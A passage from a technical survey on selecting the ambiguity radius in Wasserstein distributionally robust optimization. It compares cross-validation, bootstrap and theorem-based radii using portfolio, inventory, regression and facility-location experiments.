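Pooling selects ε = 0, which has the lowest average cost. If the manager instead averages the best radius from each fold and counts the tie as 0, she gets 0.75, which was not the best radius for any fold. On the full data she buys on the spot market at both radii, but her certificate is 9 at ε = 0 and 9.75 at ε = 0.75. If she counts the tie as 3, the average is 1.5 and she signs the contract. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn allow any of the tied radii, so their version leaves this choice open. Averaging two good radii can also give a worse one between them, as it would here, because the pooled cost is higher at 1 and 2 than at 0 or 3.

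Kannan and colleagues designed their procedure for decisions based on a forecast. Suppose the manager uses a regression to predict tomorrow's price from the weather, and centres the ambiguity set on the forecast plus the regression's past errors. In the simplest of three variants, she ignores the weather when choosing the radius. In the second, she refits the regression on each training set and scores the resulting decisions on the held-out prices.

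The third variant selects a radius specifically for tomorrow's weather. Since she may have no past prices from days with exactly that weather, she fits another regression to the held-out fold and adds its errors to its price prediction for tomorrow. This gives her artificial prices on which to score the decisions, but she has to repeat the tuning for every new weather forecast. The simplest variant needs less computation, but its radius tends to zero as n grows, even if the regression has the wrong form and a positive radius would still help.

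### The bootstrap rule

A radius with a low average cost may come with an unreliable certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore propose a second rule, which aims directly at a reliability of 1 − β:

1. Draw n observations from the data at random, with replacement. The resample contains some observations more than once and leaves out about 37% of them.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the robust problem on the resample. Record the certificate, and the average cost of the decision on the left-out observations.
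3. Repeat the first two steps for, say, 50 resamples.
4. Select the smallest radius whose certificate was at least as high as the average cost on the left-out observations in a fraction 1 − β of the resamples. For β = 10%, that means 45 of the 50.
5. Solve the robust problem with this radius on the original data.

With 28 candidates, the holdout method requires solving 28 robust problems, five-fold cross-validation 141 and the bootstrap rule 1,401.

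Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found in simulations that the certificates held more often than the target required. They suggest that the cause may be dependence between the resamples, which all come from the same data. Another possible cause is that the bootstrap rule sets the radius to cover a larger error than necessary. If a decision stays the same in every resample and its cost has standard deviation σ, its average cost in the full sample typically differs from its true cost by σ/√n. But the rule compares the average on a resample with the average on the left-out observations. These typically differ by √(2 + e)·σ/√n, or about 2.2σ/√n, because the left-out group is small and shares no observations with the resample. A radius that covers this gap in 90% of resamples is therefore about 2.2 times as large as necessary, and the actual reliability is about 99.7%.

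This can't be the whole explanation, because decisions change from one resample to the next. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also used a variant of the rule to choose a constant to add to the sample average approximation's estimated cost, and there the reliability came close to the target.

### The choice of criterion

The criterion can matter as much as the procedure. The four held-out prices lead to three different radii, depending on what the manager wants from them:

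| Criterion | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | Selected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average held-out cost | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of held-out costs no higher than the certificate | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 2, for a target of 75% |
| Highest held-out cost | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

Four prices are far too few for a real decision, but the conflict between the criteria does not go away with more data.

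Average cost depends only on the decision, so radii that lead to the same decision have the same average cost. In Scarf's stock-ordering problem with unbounded demand, the radius never affects the order, so average cost gives no basis for choosing one. Reliability also depends on the certificate, which the manager can raise without changing her decision, for example by adding a constant to the sample average approximation. If she wants both a low cost and a reliable bound, she could tune the decision for average cost and calibrate the bound separately.

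Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) select the radius by reliability in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They start from a model that predicts a probability distribution for some quantity, such as the length of a power outage. They use held-out data to find where the model puts too much or too little probability, and from these errors they estimate a map that moves the predicted outcomes towards the true distribution. They then apply the map to every distribution in the ambiguity set. This is the "diagnostic transport" of the title. Their theorem gives a valid radius for the reshaped set, but in their experiments they choose the radius on validation data.

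In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a buyer orders a quantity in advance at a price of 1 per unit and pays 20 for each unit she is short. They divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten. They try the candidate radii in increasing order, solving the robust problem for each and counting the batches whose average cost is no higher than the certificate. They select the first radius for which at least 90% of the batches meet this condition. If none qualifies, they keep doubling the largest radius until one does. They also record the average validation cost but don't use it to select the radius.

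Zhou and colleagues point out that covering a batch average, covering the true expected cost, and containing the true distribution are different criteria. The batch size also affects the radius. Suppose costs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. To cover 90% of batches of ten, a certificate must lie 1.28σ/√10, or about 0.4σ, above the expected cost, even if the buyer knows the source distribution exactly. With batches of 100, the margin falls to 0.13σ. A radius selected this way therefore need not shrink to zero as the data accumulate. Part of it covers random variation in the next ten outcomes rather than estimation error, which may suit a buyer with a fixed budget for ten days.

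### Tail risk and bias-aware cross-validation

An insurer may care less about average cost than about rare, very large losses. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, study a criterion for such cases, the entropic risk:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\alpha\cdot\text{cost})\big].$$

The number α > 0 measures how strongly the decision-maker dislikes risk. Because of the exponential, a few large costs can account for most of the result.

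Suppose a decision costs nothing 99% of the time and 10 otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.1, but its entropic risk at α = 1 is 5.4. A validation fold of 20 observations has an 82% chance of containing no large cost, in which case the estimated risk is 0. If the fold contains one large cost, the estimate is 7.0. Over many folds, the estimates average about 1.3, far below the true 5.4. They are biased downward because the logarithm is concave, so an overestimate of the expectation inside it raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

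Sadana and colleagues use the entropic formula, instead of a plain average, to combine the scores from the folds. For folds of equal size, this is the same as pooling all the held-out costs before taking the logarithm. With 100 observations in five folds, the average estimate in the example rises to 3.6, which is still too low. They prove that the cross-validated score underestimates the risk on average for every radius and every number of folds.

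The bias affects the selection because it varies with the radius. Small radii tend to produce decisions that are more exposed to rare losses, and the risk of these decisions is the hardest to estimate from a small sample. Suppose a small radius leads to a decision with a risk of 5.4, and a larger radius leads to a better decision whose loss is always 4. In 37% of datasets with 100 observations, no large loss appears, so the riskier decision has an estimated risk of 0 and cross-validation selects the smaller radius.

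Bias-aware cross-validation adds a correction before comparing the radii:

1. For each candidate radius, run k-fold cross-validation. Keep the estimated risk and all the held-out costs.
2. Fit a probability distribution to these costs, taking particular care with the upper tail.
3. Draw many samples from the fitted distribution and estimate the risk from each. Compare the estimates with the risk of the fitted distribution itself, which is known. The typical shortfall is the correction.
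4. Add the correction to the estimated risk, and select the radius with the lowest total.

Resampling the observed costs would not be enough in the third step, because no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest one observed. Sadana and colleagues also found that a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood corrected too little of the bias. They instead fit a mixture of normal distributions, either by matching the behaviour of the risk estimates or by giving the mixture a separate component for the tail. The quality of the correction therefore depends on how well the mixture models losses that have not yet been observed.

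The ambiguity set also had to change, because in a 1- or 2-Wasserstein ball the adversary can make the entropic risk infinite at any positive radius. The new set uses a version of the Wasserstein distance in which the adversary can move each observation by at most ε.

### Errors in a validated radius

In five-fold cross-validation, each training set contains 0.8n of the n observations. If the best radius shrinks as n^(−1/2), the procedure selects a radius about 12% too large for the full dataset. Multiplying it by √0.8 would correct this, provided the assumed rate is right. Holding out one observation at a time nearly removes the mismatch but requires solving the optimization problem n times for each radius.

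Noise is often the larger problem. The investor with ten assets and 30 observations holds out 20% of her data, so she validates on six observations. Her objective puts most of its weight on the worst 20% of losses, or 1.2 of those six observations, so her score depends mostly on a single bad year. She scores every radius on the same validation data, so some of the noise cancels when she compares them, but less cancels between radii that lead to very different portfolios. Because of the optimizer's curse, the lowest of 28 noisy scores is also too low on average, so she shouldn't report it as her expected cost.

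Blanchet and colleagues warn that in multivariate regression, the holdout method and leave-one-out cross-validation don't guarantee consistency, so they may fail to identify the optimal decision even as the sample grows without limit. In the classical theory of choosing between linear models, consistency requires the held-out share to approach 100% while the training set also keeps growing. Five-fold cross-validation holds out 20%, and Blanchet and colleagues doubt that five folds suit every sample size. Inconsistency matters more when the goal is to identify the right model than when it is to achieve a low loss. With a fixed list of radii and a growing validation set, the average losses converge to their true values, and the selected radius soon performs almost as well as the best on the list.

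If each day's spot price resembles the previous day's, a random split puts near-copies of the validation prices in the training set. The validation scores then look too good, and the selected radius is probably too small. The manager can reduce this problem by validating on days after the training period. In a study of power outages, Zhou and colleagues tuned each month's radius on the preceding 12 months.

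Dependent data also contain less information than the same number of independent observations. If the correlation between prices on neighbouring days is one half and halves with each further day, the average of 600 prices is as uncertain as the average of 200 independent ones. Resampling whole blocks of time may help, but Zhou and colleagues caution that it does not by itself establish a confidence statement.

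### The guarantee after tuning

The theorems about the Wasserstein ball apply to a radius that the manager fixes before she sees the data. If she tunes the radius on the same data, it varies with the dataset and may be small exactly when the empirical distribution is far from the source. With the four prices, pooling selected ε = 0, so her certificate is 9, the same value she would have reported without robustness.

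The holdout method allows her to replace the lost guarantee with a different one. She computed the 28 candidate decisions without using the validation data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them, and she can divide the failure probability equally among them. If prices lie between 0 and 20, then with 95% probability the true expected cost of the selected decision is at most its validation average plus

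$$20\sqrt{\frac{\log(28/0.05)}{2m}},$$

where m is the number of validation prices. With 600 of them, the margin is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for a single decision fixed in advance. The bound makes no use of the ambiguity set, and it requires independent prices. After k-fold cross-validation or the bootstrap rule, no such bound is available without new data, because the final decision depends on every observation.

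Zhou and colleagues also describe a compromise that keeps the radius formula from their theorem but estimates its unknown error term by bootstrapping. They call the result a practical proxy because the bootstrap doesn't automatically achieve the accuracy the theorem assumes.

### Calculating the radius without refitting

For linear regression, a high-dimensional theory predicts the cross-validated radius without repeatedly solving the robust problem. It applies when the number of coefficients and the number of observations are both large and of comparable size, say 500 coefficients and 1,000 observations. One can then calculate the estimation error of the robust coefficients precisely for each radius by solving a convex-concave optimization problem with four scalar variables, regardless of the number of coefficients. The statistician selects the radius with the smallest predicted error. In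 simulations, the predictions closely match the actual errors, and the selected radius agrees with the one from cross-validation.

The agreement makes sense even though cross-validation measures prediction error and the theory measures error in the coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared prediction error equals the noise variance plus the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. The noise variance doesn't depend on the radius, so the same radius minimises both errors. Calculating the radius from theory takes less computation than cross-validation, but it usually relies on a model of how the data arose. It also requires the noise level and the overall size of the true coefficients, which the statistician has to estimate.

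Blanchet and colleagues report a similar result for estimating a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix. The radius with the smallest expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a closed formula gives the constant in terms of the true covariance matrix. The derivation relies on an explicit solution for the robust estimator, so each new problem needs its own derivation.

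## What experiments show when the two are compared

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared several ways of choosing the radius on the ten-asset portfolio problem. They specified the distribution of returns, so they could calculate each portfolio's true expected cost, which a real investor never knows. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on classification, regression and scheduling problems. Few of them computed a radius from a theorem to compare with the one chosen by validation, so most of the evidence concerns radii chosen in other ways.

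### The ten-asset portfolio

In this market, each asset's return is the sum of a factor common to all ten assets and a random term of its own, both normally distributed. For a normal distribution, the worst 20% of losses, whose average the investor weights by ten, lie on average 1.4 standard deviations above the expected loss. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ therefore has a true cost of

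$$-\mu + 10\,(-\mu + 1.4\,\sigma) \;=\; 14\,\sigma - 11\,\mu.$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated 200 datasets at each of three sample sizes (30, 300 and 3,000 observations). At every radius, they recorded each portfolio's true cost and whether the certificate was at least that high.

In all of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulations, the true cost fell as the radius grew from zero to a critical value, then rose. A moderate amount of robustness therefore lowered the cost even though the distribution never changed. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose steeply towards 1 near the critical radius. The cost was thus still falling while the certificates were noticeably unreliable, and it began to rise once nearly all of them held. They saw this pattern throughout but could not confirm it theoretically.

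*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a similar curve for n = 10, 100 and 500 and radii from 0.0001 to 1. At the smallest radius, the robust portfolio did about as well as the sample average approximation. As the radius grew, performance improved, peaked at a small-to-moderate radius and then declined, while reliability increased. Extra data helped little at large radii, where the worst possible returns largely determined the portfolio.

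In the ten-asset market, a radius close to the critical one gives a nearly minimal cost and a fairly reliable certificate. But an investor who cares about the certificate has to find that radius quite accurately. Cost is nearly flat around its minimum, but reliability changes steeply there, so a radius that is somewhat too small may make her certificate much less reliable.

### Choosing for cost and choosing for reliability

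Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn next selected radii by the holdout method and by five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they found an oracle radius for each dataset, the candidate with the lowest true cost as measured on 200,000 extra observations from the true distribution. No investor could use this method, but it shows the best that any selection rule could achieve.

With either rule, the robust portfolios tended to have a lower true cost than those of the sample average approximation. They also tended to outperform a competing robust method, whose ambiguity set contains the distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test. The sample average approximation underestimated the cost of its portfolios, especially when data were scarce.

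Cross-validation gave slightly lower costs than the holdout method, and significantly higher certificates and reliability. One likely reason is that it averages the radii from five runs. When data are scarce, a single holdout run may well select a radius of zero, which leaves the certificate with no margin. The average is rarely zero, because all five runs would have to select zero.

Even so, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that choosing the radius for low cost can reduce reliability. Better validation would not solve this problem, because the oracle had it too. For some datasets, the portfolio with no robustness happens to perform well, so the oracle selects a radius near zero even if the certificate is far below the true cost.

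Their bootstrap rule erred in the other direction, with certificates whose reliability exceeded both of its targets, 75% and 90%.

Averaged over the 200 datasets, the radii from all these methods, including the oracle radius and the bootstrap radii for both targets, shrank roughly as n^(−1/2). The classical formula's radius shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so each hundredfold increase in data multiplies its ratio to the selected radii by about 6.3. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn concluded that the theoretical rate is too pessimistic in practice.

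They also argued that n^(−1/2) is probably the best possible rate. For a decision fixed in advance, the average cost in the data differs from the true cost by an amount of order n^(−1/2). The certificate adds a penalty proportional to the radius ε, so if the radius shrank any faster, the penalty would soon be too small to cover that difference.

In a further experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn took a portfolio they had already selected and estimated the probability that it would beat all three of the riskiest assets. They computed worst-case upper and lower bounds on this probability using 300 datasets and a version of cross-validation that chose the smallest radius at which the upper bound covered the held-out estimate. These radii shrank even faster than those in the portfolio problem. They suggest that this is because nothing was being optimised. The radius then only has to cover random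 error, without also correcting the downward bias that the optimizer's curse adds.

### How large the theorem's radius is in numbers

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared rates but did not compute the classical radius for their market. By a rough calculation using the earlier figure of 2.6 (from Fournier's constants at n = 3,000), even the evenly spread portfolio, which has the smallest penalty, would have a penalty of 13. Losing all her capital for certain would score only 1 + 10 = 11 on the investor's scale, so the certificate would be worthless. She would hold 10% of each asset for practically any dataset.

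Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, computed a radius from a theorem. Their method is for scientists who can simulate a process, such as the interaction of predators and prey, but can't write down the probability of an observed outcome. These scientists train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and outcomes to estimate which parameters produced a real observation. With few simulations, the network tends to be overconfident, and its ranges contain the true parameters less often than they should. Laplante and colleagues instead train it against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the simulated pairs.

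At n = 1,024, the theorem's radius was about 8.90, 69 times the bootstrap radius of 0.129. Holdout selection also gave radii substantially smaller than the theorem's. Robust training consistently improved coverage and calibration across the benchmark tasks.

Simulation can also give a radius with a coverage guarantee if one knows roughly what the source distribution looks like. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) assumes that the source belongs to a known family with a few parameters. Papagoudis and Boskos draw many distributions from the family, simulate many datasets from each, and calculate how far each dataset lies from the distribution that produced it. For each distribution, they find the radius that would have been large enough in, say, 70% of the datasets. They use the largest of these radii for the whole family.

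In one example, a planner uses records of 100 incidents to choose sites for two fire stations in a city 10 units long and 1 unit wide. Every distribution in the family places all incidents within a stretch 6 units long. For a confidence level of 70%, the simulation gave a radius of 0.319.

The general formula for bounded data gives a much larger radius even in this two-dimensional problem. Its margin for bad luck alone is

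$$6\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.3)}{2\cdot 100}} \approx 0.47.$$

Much of the excess therefore comes from requiring the formula to work for every distribution on that range, when the planner is considering only a narrow family. To use the smaller radius, she has to assume that the true distribution belongs to that family, which the data may not support.

Papagoudis and Boskos used the simulated radius to test a different shape of ambiguity set. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the total transport cost, so the worst case can concentrate all of it in one part of the city. Their local sets divide the city into three regions and set a separate limit for the probability that starts in each, here 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. They calibrated both kinds of set to the same 70% confidence and compared the resulting station locations on 100 simulated datasets. The local sets led to a lower true cost in 93%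 of trials for one station and 68% for the other.

The three local budgets add up to 0.404, more than the ball's 0.319, but the adversary could not concentrate that total on the area that a station serves. Two sets with the same probability of containing the source distribution can thus lead to decisions of different quality. Papagoudis and Boskos did not include a cross-validated radius, so their experiment can't show whether tuning an ordinary ball would have eliminated the difference.

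Other researchers describe the theoretical radius as too large without calculating it for their own problems. Kannan and colleagues do this, and so do Xu and Burer (2017) in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes the same point. These remarks are probably right, but they repeat a common view without adding measurements. The scarcity of measurements reflects normal practice. According to *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), practitioners rarely fix the radius in advance and usually select it from a list by cross-validation.

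### The smallest radius that would have worked

A researcher with plenty of test data can find out how large the radius really had to be. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) does this for a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, on an artificial classification problem. The experiment compares three radii at each sample size:

- the radius that five-fold cross-validation selects from the training data;
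- the radius with the lowest error on 100,000 test observations;
- the smallest radius whose certificate was higher than the test loss in at least 95% of trials.

All three shrank approximately as n^(−1/2), which agrees with a theorem in the same paper.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) repeats the comparison for a regression that predicts a quantile, such as the level that 90% of outcomes fall below. With 100 trials at each sample size from n = 10 to n = 10,000, the three radii again shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2).

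In these problems, the ratio between the smallest reliable radius and the cross-validated one stays roughly constant as the sample grows. If the manager knew this ratio, she could multiply her validated radius by it to get a reliable certificate. But she would need a large test set to measure it, and the experiments give no evidence that it carries over to other problems. The profile method of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy also gives a radius of order n^(−1/2). Where validated radii follow that rate too, the two radii differ only by a roughly constant factor.

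A theorem with the right rate can still have a very large constant. The quantile regression paper gives an explicit formula for the case in which the predictors are fixed in advance. With 30 predictors, a 90% quantile, noise of standard deviation 1 and a 5% failure probability, one of its terms alone is at least

$$540\sqrt{\frac{30}{n}},$$

or about 30 at n = 10,000. In the experiment the predictors were random, so the two cases are not identical, but the largest radius on the list of candidates was 2. Most of the factor of 540 comes from the failure probability, which enters this term as 1/β and not as a logarithm.

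One could also take only the rate from the theorem and set the constant to 1, which gives ε = n^(−1/2). The same paper tries this with 30 predictors and noise whose true 90% quantile is 6.41. At n = 30, the average estimate of this quantile was 1.79 from ordinary quantile regression and 6.64 from the robust version with the 2-Wasserstein distance. At n = 200, the ordinary estimate was 6.00 and the robust one 7.73. The robust estimate was now further from the true value, but its test loss was still lower, because the loss for a 90% quantile penalizes predicting too low much more than predicting too high.

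This rule worked well here, but it can't be right in general because it ignores the units of the data. If the manager records prices in cents instead of dollars, every distance grows a hundredfold, but the rule gives the same radius. The choice of norm has a similar effect. In a related test, the paper measured distance by the largest change in any one variable, so the adversary could shift all 30 predictors as far as it could shift one. With the 1-Wasserstein distance and little data, the regression then predicted barely better than a model that ignored the predictors.

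### Certificates from resampled data

Xu and Burer tested whether a resampled radius gives reliable certificates in problems with yes-or-no choices. In one of their three problems, a project manager wants an upper bound on a project's average duration when the duration of each activity is random and the longest chain of activities determines the total. In all three, no one commits to a decision before the uncertainty is resolved, so only the certificate matters.

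They randomly split the data into training and validation parts 100 times. For each candidate radius, they counted how often the bound from the training part was at least as high as the average on the validation part. They then used the radius for which this happened in 90% of the splits. To check the result, they generated 100 new problems at each sample size and compared the bounds with averages from 100,000 simulated outcomes. The table shows how often the bound held.

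| Problem | n = 10 to 80 | n = 160 | n = 320 | n = 640 | n = 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum of three random numbers | 100% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Project with seven activities | 100% | 97% | 98% | 97% | not tested |
| Choosing among four items under a weight limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the true reliability had been the 90% target, the bound would have held in at least 97 of 100 trials less than 1% of the time, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. As with the bootstrap rule, part of it probably comes from noise in the validation averages. The candidate radii were also widely spaced, in steps of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1, so the selected radius was often larger than necessary. In the problem with the weight limit, Xu and Burer had to replace the exact worst case with an upper bound that they could compute, which adds a further margin.

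The bounds still became tighter as the sample size n grew. For small n they were weaker than those of a rival method that used the exact means and covariances, but for large n they were stronger.

In two of the three problems, the random quantities followed a lognormal distribution, whose tails are too heavy for the classical theorem to give any radius. Resampling gave a usable radius, although the theory did not guarantee that it would.

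### When validation chose a poor radius

Kannan and colleagues adapted the ten-asset problem so that the investor could predict returns from data such as economic indicators. They simulated 3, 10 or 100 predictors, three of which affected returns, and between 20 and 5,050 observations. The investor always fitted a linear regression. This model was correct in one version of the market, but in two others returns depended on the square root or the square of the predictors.

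For each setting, Kannan and colleagues generated 50 datasets and 20 new values of the predictors. They used 20,000 simulated returns to measure how much more each portfolio cost than the best one for those values. They chose every radius by five-fold cross-validation from the same 28 candidates that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used.

The robust portfolios did better than the non-robust ones in almost every setting, and most clearly when data were scarce. The exception was the market with squared predictors, where the robust portfolio did worse than the non-robust one when the investor had many observations and selected one radius for all values of the predictors.

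This probably happened because the linear model's error varied with the predictors. A single radius that is right on average may be much too large for some values and too small for others. When Kannan and colleagues chose a separate radius for each new value of the predictors, the robust method performed well even though the model was wrong. But with few predictors and little data, a single radius did better, presumably because the separate radii were noisier.

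Ignoring the predictors when choosing the radius usually gave worse results, especially with many predictors and few observations. In the market with squared predictors, the single radius chosen using the regression did not shrink to zero, and its certificates stayed well above the best achievable cost.

The n^(−1/2) rate is therefore not universal. It appears when sampling error is the only problem, but model error remains however much data the investor collects. Zhou and colleagues let their list of candidate radii grow because a largest candidate that shrank with n might exclude the radius needed for persistent model error.

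Kannan and colleagues also tested a divergence ball, in which the adversary can only reweight the observed outcomes. It did not significantly improve on the non-robust method when there were few predictors, and it gave an intermediate improvement when there were many. They used the same validation method, so the type of ambiguity set can matter as much as how the investor chooses its radius.

### How far the results generalise

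There is strong evidence that the classical formula gives much larger radii than validation does, though few researchers have measured the gap. Laplante and colleagues found a factor of about 70 between the theorem's radius and the bootstrap's, and calculations for other problems also give radii far larger than researchers would try. For the newer guarantees, with radii of order n^(−1/2), the gap depends on the constants and may be much smaller.

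In some problems, such as Scarf's stock orders, the gap does not affect the decision. According to the later quantile regression paper, the same is true of the robust quantile regression that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which uses fixed predictors and a 1-Wasserstein ball. In most of these experiments, robust and non-robust decisions also become similar with ample data, provided the radius shrinks.

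It is less certain that a validated radius gives a lower cost than every guarantee-based one. Testing this would require solving the same problem with both kinds of radius and comparing the true costs. The portfolio experiments provide indirect evidence, since the cost rises beyond the critical radius and the classical formula gives a radius far beyond it. But one of the smaller guarantee-based radii might still do as well as cross-validation.

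A radius chosen using held-out data can also carry a guarantee. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the distribution and a second to predict how large the radius must be. It then corrects the second model's errors with conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from the errors on held-out cases. In controlled experiments, the coverage was reliable, but the method did not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions than the alternatives.

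Nearly all of these experiments scored decisions under the source distribution, either with new draws from it or by exact calculation. They therefore measure out-of-sample cost and reliability without any distribution shift. This is true even in the markets where Kannan and colleagues gave the investor the wrong regression model, because the returns that determined her cost came from the same market as her data.

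## Why the radius with the lowest average cost is small

In the ten-asset simulations, the true cost was lowest at a radius far smaller than the one the classical formula gives. Distribution shift does not cause this gap, so the explanation below assumes that the source and target distributions are the same.

### A valid certificate does not make a decision cheaper

The gap exists partly because the classical radius protects against errors in the whole distribution, while a valid certificate only has to protect against errors in the cost of the chosen decision. Under the newer guarantees, a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough for that.

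Even this smaller radius is chosen to make the certificate valid, not to improve the decision. Lam (2021) points out in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that a valid bound on a decision's cost doesn't imply that the decision is good. A manager can always get a valid bound by making her ambiguity set large enough. For example, if the mean spot price is 9, the factory manager's certificate at ε = 2 is certain to be valid, but she pays 1 more under the contract than she would on average on the spot market.

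If she selects the radius by average cost, the certificate does not affect her choice. The choice depends only on how much robustness improves the decision, and in many problems that improvement is very small or zero.

### Problems in which the radius has no effect

The radius can't change the decision when every decision has the same steepness, as in Scarf's stock-ordering problem. For a concrete case, suppose a shop orders x units of a product. Each unit of unmet demand costs it 4, and each unsold unit costs it 1:

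$$h(x,\xi) = 4\max(\xi-x,0) + \max(x-\xi,0).$$

The shop's cost rises by at most 4 when demand changes by one unit, however much the shop orders. The worst-case expected cost is therefore the average cost plus 4ε for every order x. Since 4ε doesn't depend on x, the shop orders the same amount at ε = 0 and at ε = 1,000, enough to meet demand on about 80% of the days in its data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this observation to Vishal Gupta.

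Their result assumes that demand can take any value, including negative ones. For this shop, ruling out negative demand makes no difference, because the adversary does most harm by raising demand, which has no upper limit. But suppose the shop buys each unit for 2, sells it for 30 and doesn't count a missed sale as a loss. Its cost is then 2x − 30·min(x, ξ), which the adversary can raise only by lowering demand. If demand could fall without limit, the steepness would be 30 for every order, and the radius would again have no effect. Because demand can't fall below zero, the radius affects the order. Once ε reaches the average demand, the adversary can move all demand to zero, and the shop orders nothing.

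The effect of the radius also depends on the choice of distance. In a small divergence ball, the penalty depends on the variance of the cost, which changes with the order quantity. A larger divergence radius can therefore change the order quantity in a problem where a larger Wasserstein radius would not.

### What a little robustness does to the mean and the variance

In most problems, the radius does affect the decision. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, calculated how a small amount of robustness changes the results on new data. They maximise a reward f(x, ξ) instead of minimising a cost, and they don't limit the adversary to a ball. He can reweight the observations as he likes, but he pays for the divergence between his distribution Q and the empirical one:

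$$\max_x \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f(x,\xi)] + \tfrac{1}{\delta}\, D_\varphi(Q,\hat P_n) \Big\}.$$

The parameter δ is a multiplier and not a radius. As δ approaches zero, reweighting becomes prohibitively expensive, and the problem turns into the sample average approximation. A larger δ makes reweighting cheaper, so the decision becomes more cautious. For small δ, the inner minimum is approximately

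$$\text{average reward} - \frac{\delta}{2\varphi''(1)}\cdot\text{variance of the reward}.$$

The formula for a divergence ball has the standard deviation in place of the variance. The two problems lead to the same decision when the radius ε is about δ² times the variance, divided by 2φ″(1), so doubling δ corresponds to roughly quadrupling the radius.

Suppose first that the decision-maker has unlimited data. Without robustness, she would choose the best decision x\*. With a small δ, she moves away from x\* by a distance proportional to δ, in a direction that reduces the variance. The mean reward peaks at x\*, where its slope is zero, so this step lowers the mean only by an amount of order δ². The variance usually has a nonzero slope at x\*, so the same step lowers it by an amount of order δ.

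With n observations, the decision also varies from one dataset to the next. Because the reward is concave, this scatter lowers the mean reward by an amount of order 1/n. Robustness can increase or reduce the loss from scatter, which changes the mean reward by a further amount of order δ/n in either direction. If φ″(1) = 1, as for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the main terms are

$$\text{mean}(\delta) \approx \text{mean}(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}C\delta^2 + \frac{\rho\,\delta}{2n}, \qquad \text{variance}(\delta) \approx \text{variance}(0) - 2C\delta.$$

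The mean and variance are taken over random datasets and one new observation. The constant C is positive unless the reward and its gradient are uncorrelated at x\*, and ρ can have either sign. The variance also has a correction of order δ/n, but it is small compared with 2Cδ.

If we ignore the ρ term, the decision-maker gives up Cδ²/2 of mean reward to remove 2Cδ of variance, or δ/4 of mean reward per unit of variance. At δ = 0.2, this ratio is 0.05. The first reductions in variance lower the mean reward very little, and later reductions of the same size lower it more.

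The same formula gives the δ that maximises the mean reward. This δ is zero if ρ is negative and ρ/(2Cn) if ρ is positive. When ρ is positive, the gain over the sample average approximation is ρ²/(8Cn²). With ten times as much data, the best δ is a tenth as large and the gain is a hundredth as large. This explains why robust optimization, a worst-case method, sometimes gives a higher average reward than a method that maximises the average directly, and why the improvement tends to be small.

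### The bootstrap frontier

A decision-maker can't calculate C and ρ, because they depend on the source distribution. Gotoh and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and variance for each δ by resampling:

1. Draw n observations from the data with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on this resample for every candidate δ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each decision's reward over the original n observations.
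4. Repeat the first three steps many times. For each δ, average the means. Average the variances too, and add the variance of the means across resamples.
5. Plot the mean against the variance, with one point for each δ.

The resulting curve is called the robust mean-variance frontier. The decision-maker looks for the part of the curve where reducing the variance further starts to lower the mean reward a lot. Choosing the point takes judgement because there is no formula for it.

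A simulation of the shop that buys at 2 and sells at 30 tested whether the bootstrap frontier resembles the true one. Demand came from an exponential distribution with mean 10 in 70% of cases and mean 100 in the rest, and the shop had 10, 30 or 50 past values. The bootstrap frontier's shape came closer to the true one as the sample grew. Only the shape matters for choosing δ, because stretching both axes doesn't change the trade-off. The shop's reward has a kink where demand equals the order, which violates the theory's smoothness assumptions, but the variance still fell much faster than the mean for small δ.

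### Two applications to real data

The first application is a logistic regression that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, with 569 cases and ten predictors. The reward is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model's probabilities fit the outcomes. In 25 bootstrap samples, the average reward was highest at δ = 0.2, so someone who tuned δ for the average alone would have chosen that value. The average there was 1.1% better than without robustness, and the variance was about 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

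In a separate test with three predictors, Gotoh and colleagues fitted the model to 285 of the cases and evaluated it on the other 284. The values of δ they chose using the bootstrap frontier also did well on the new cases.

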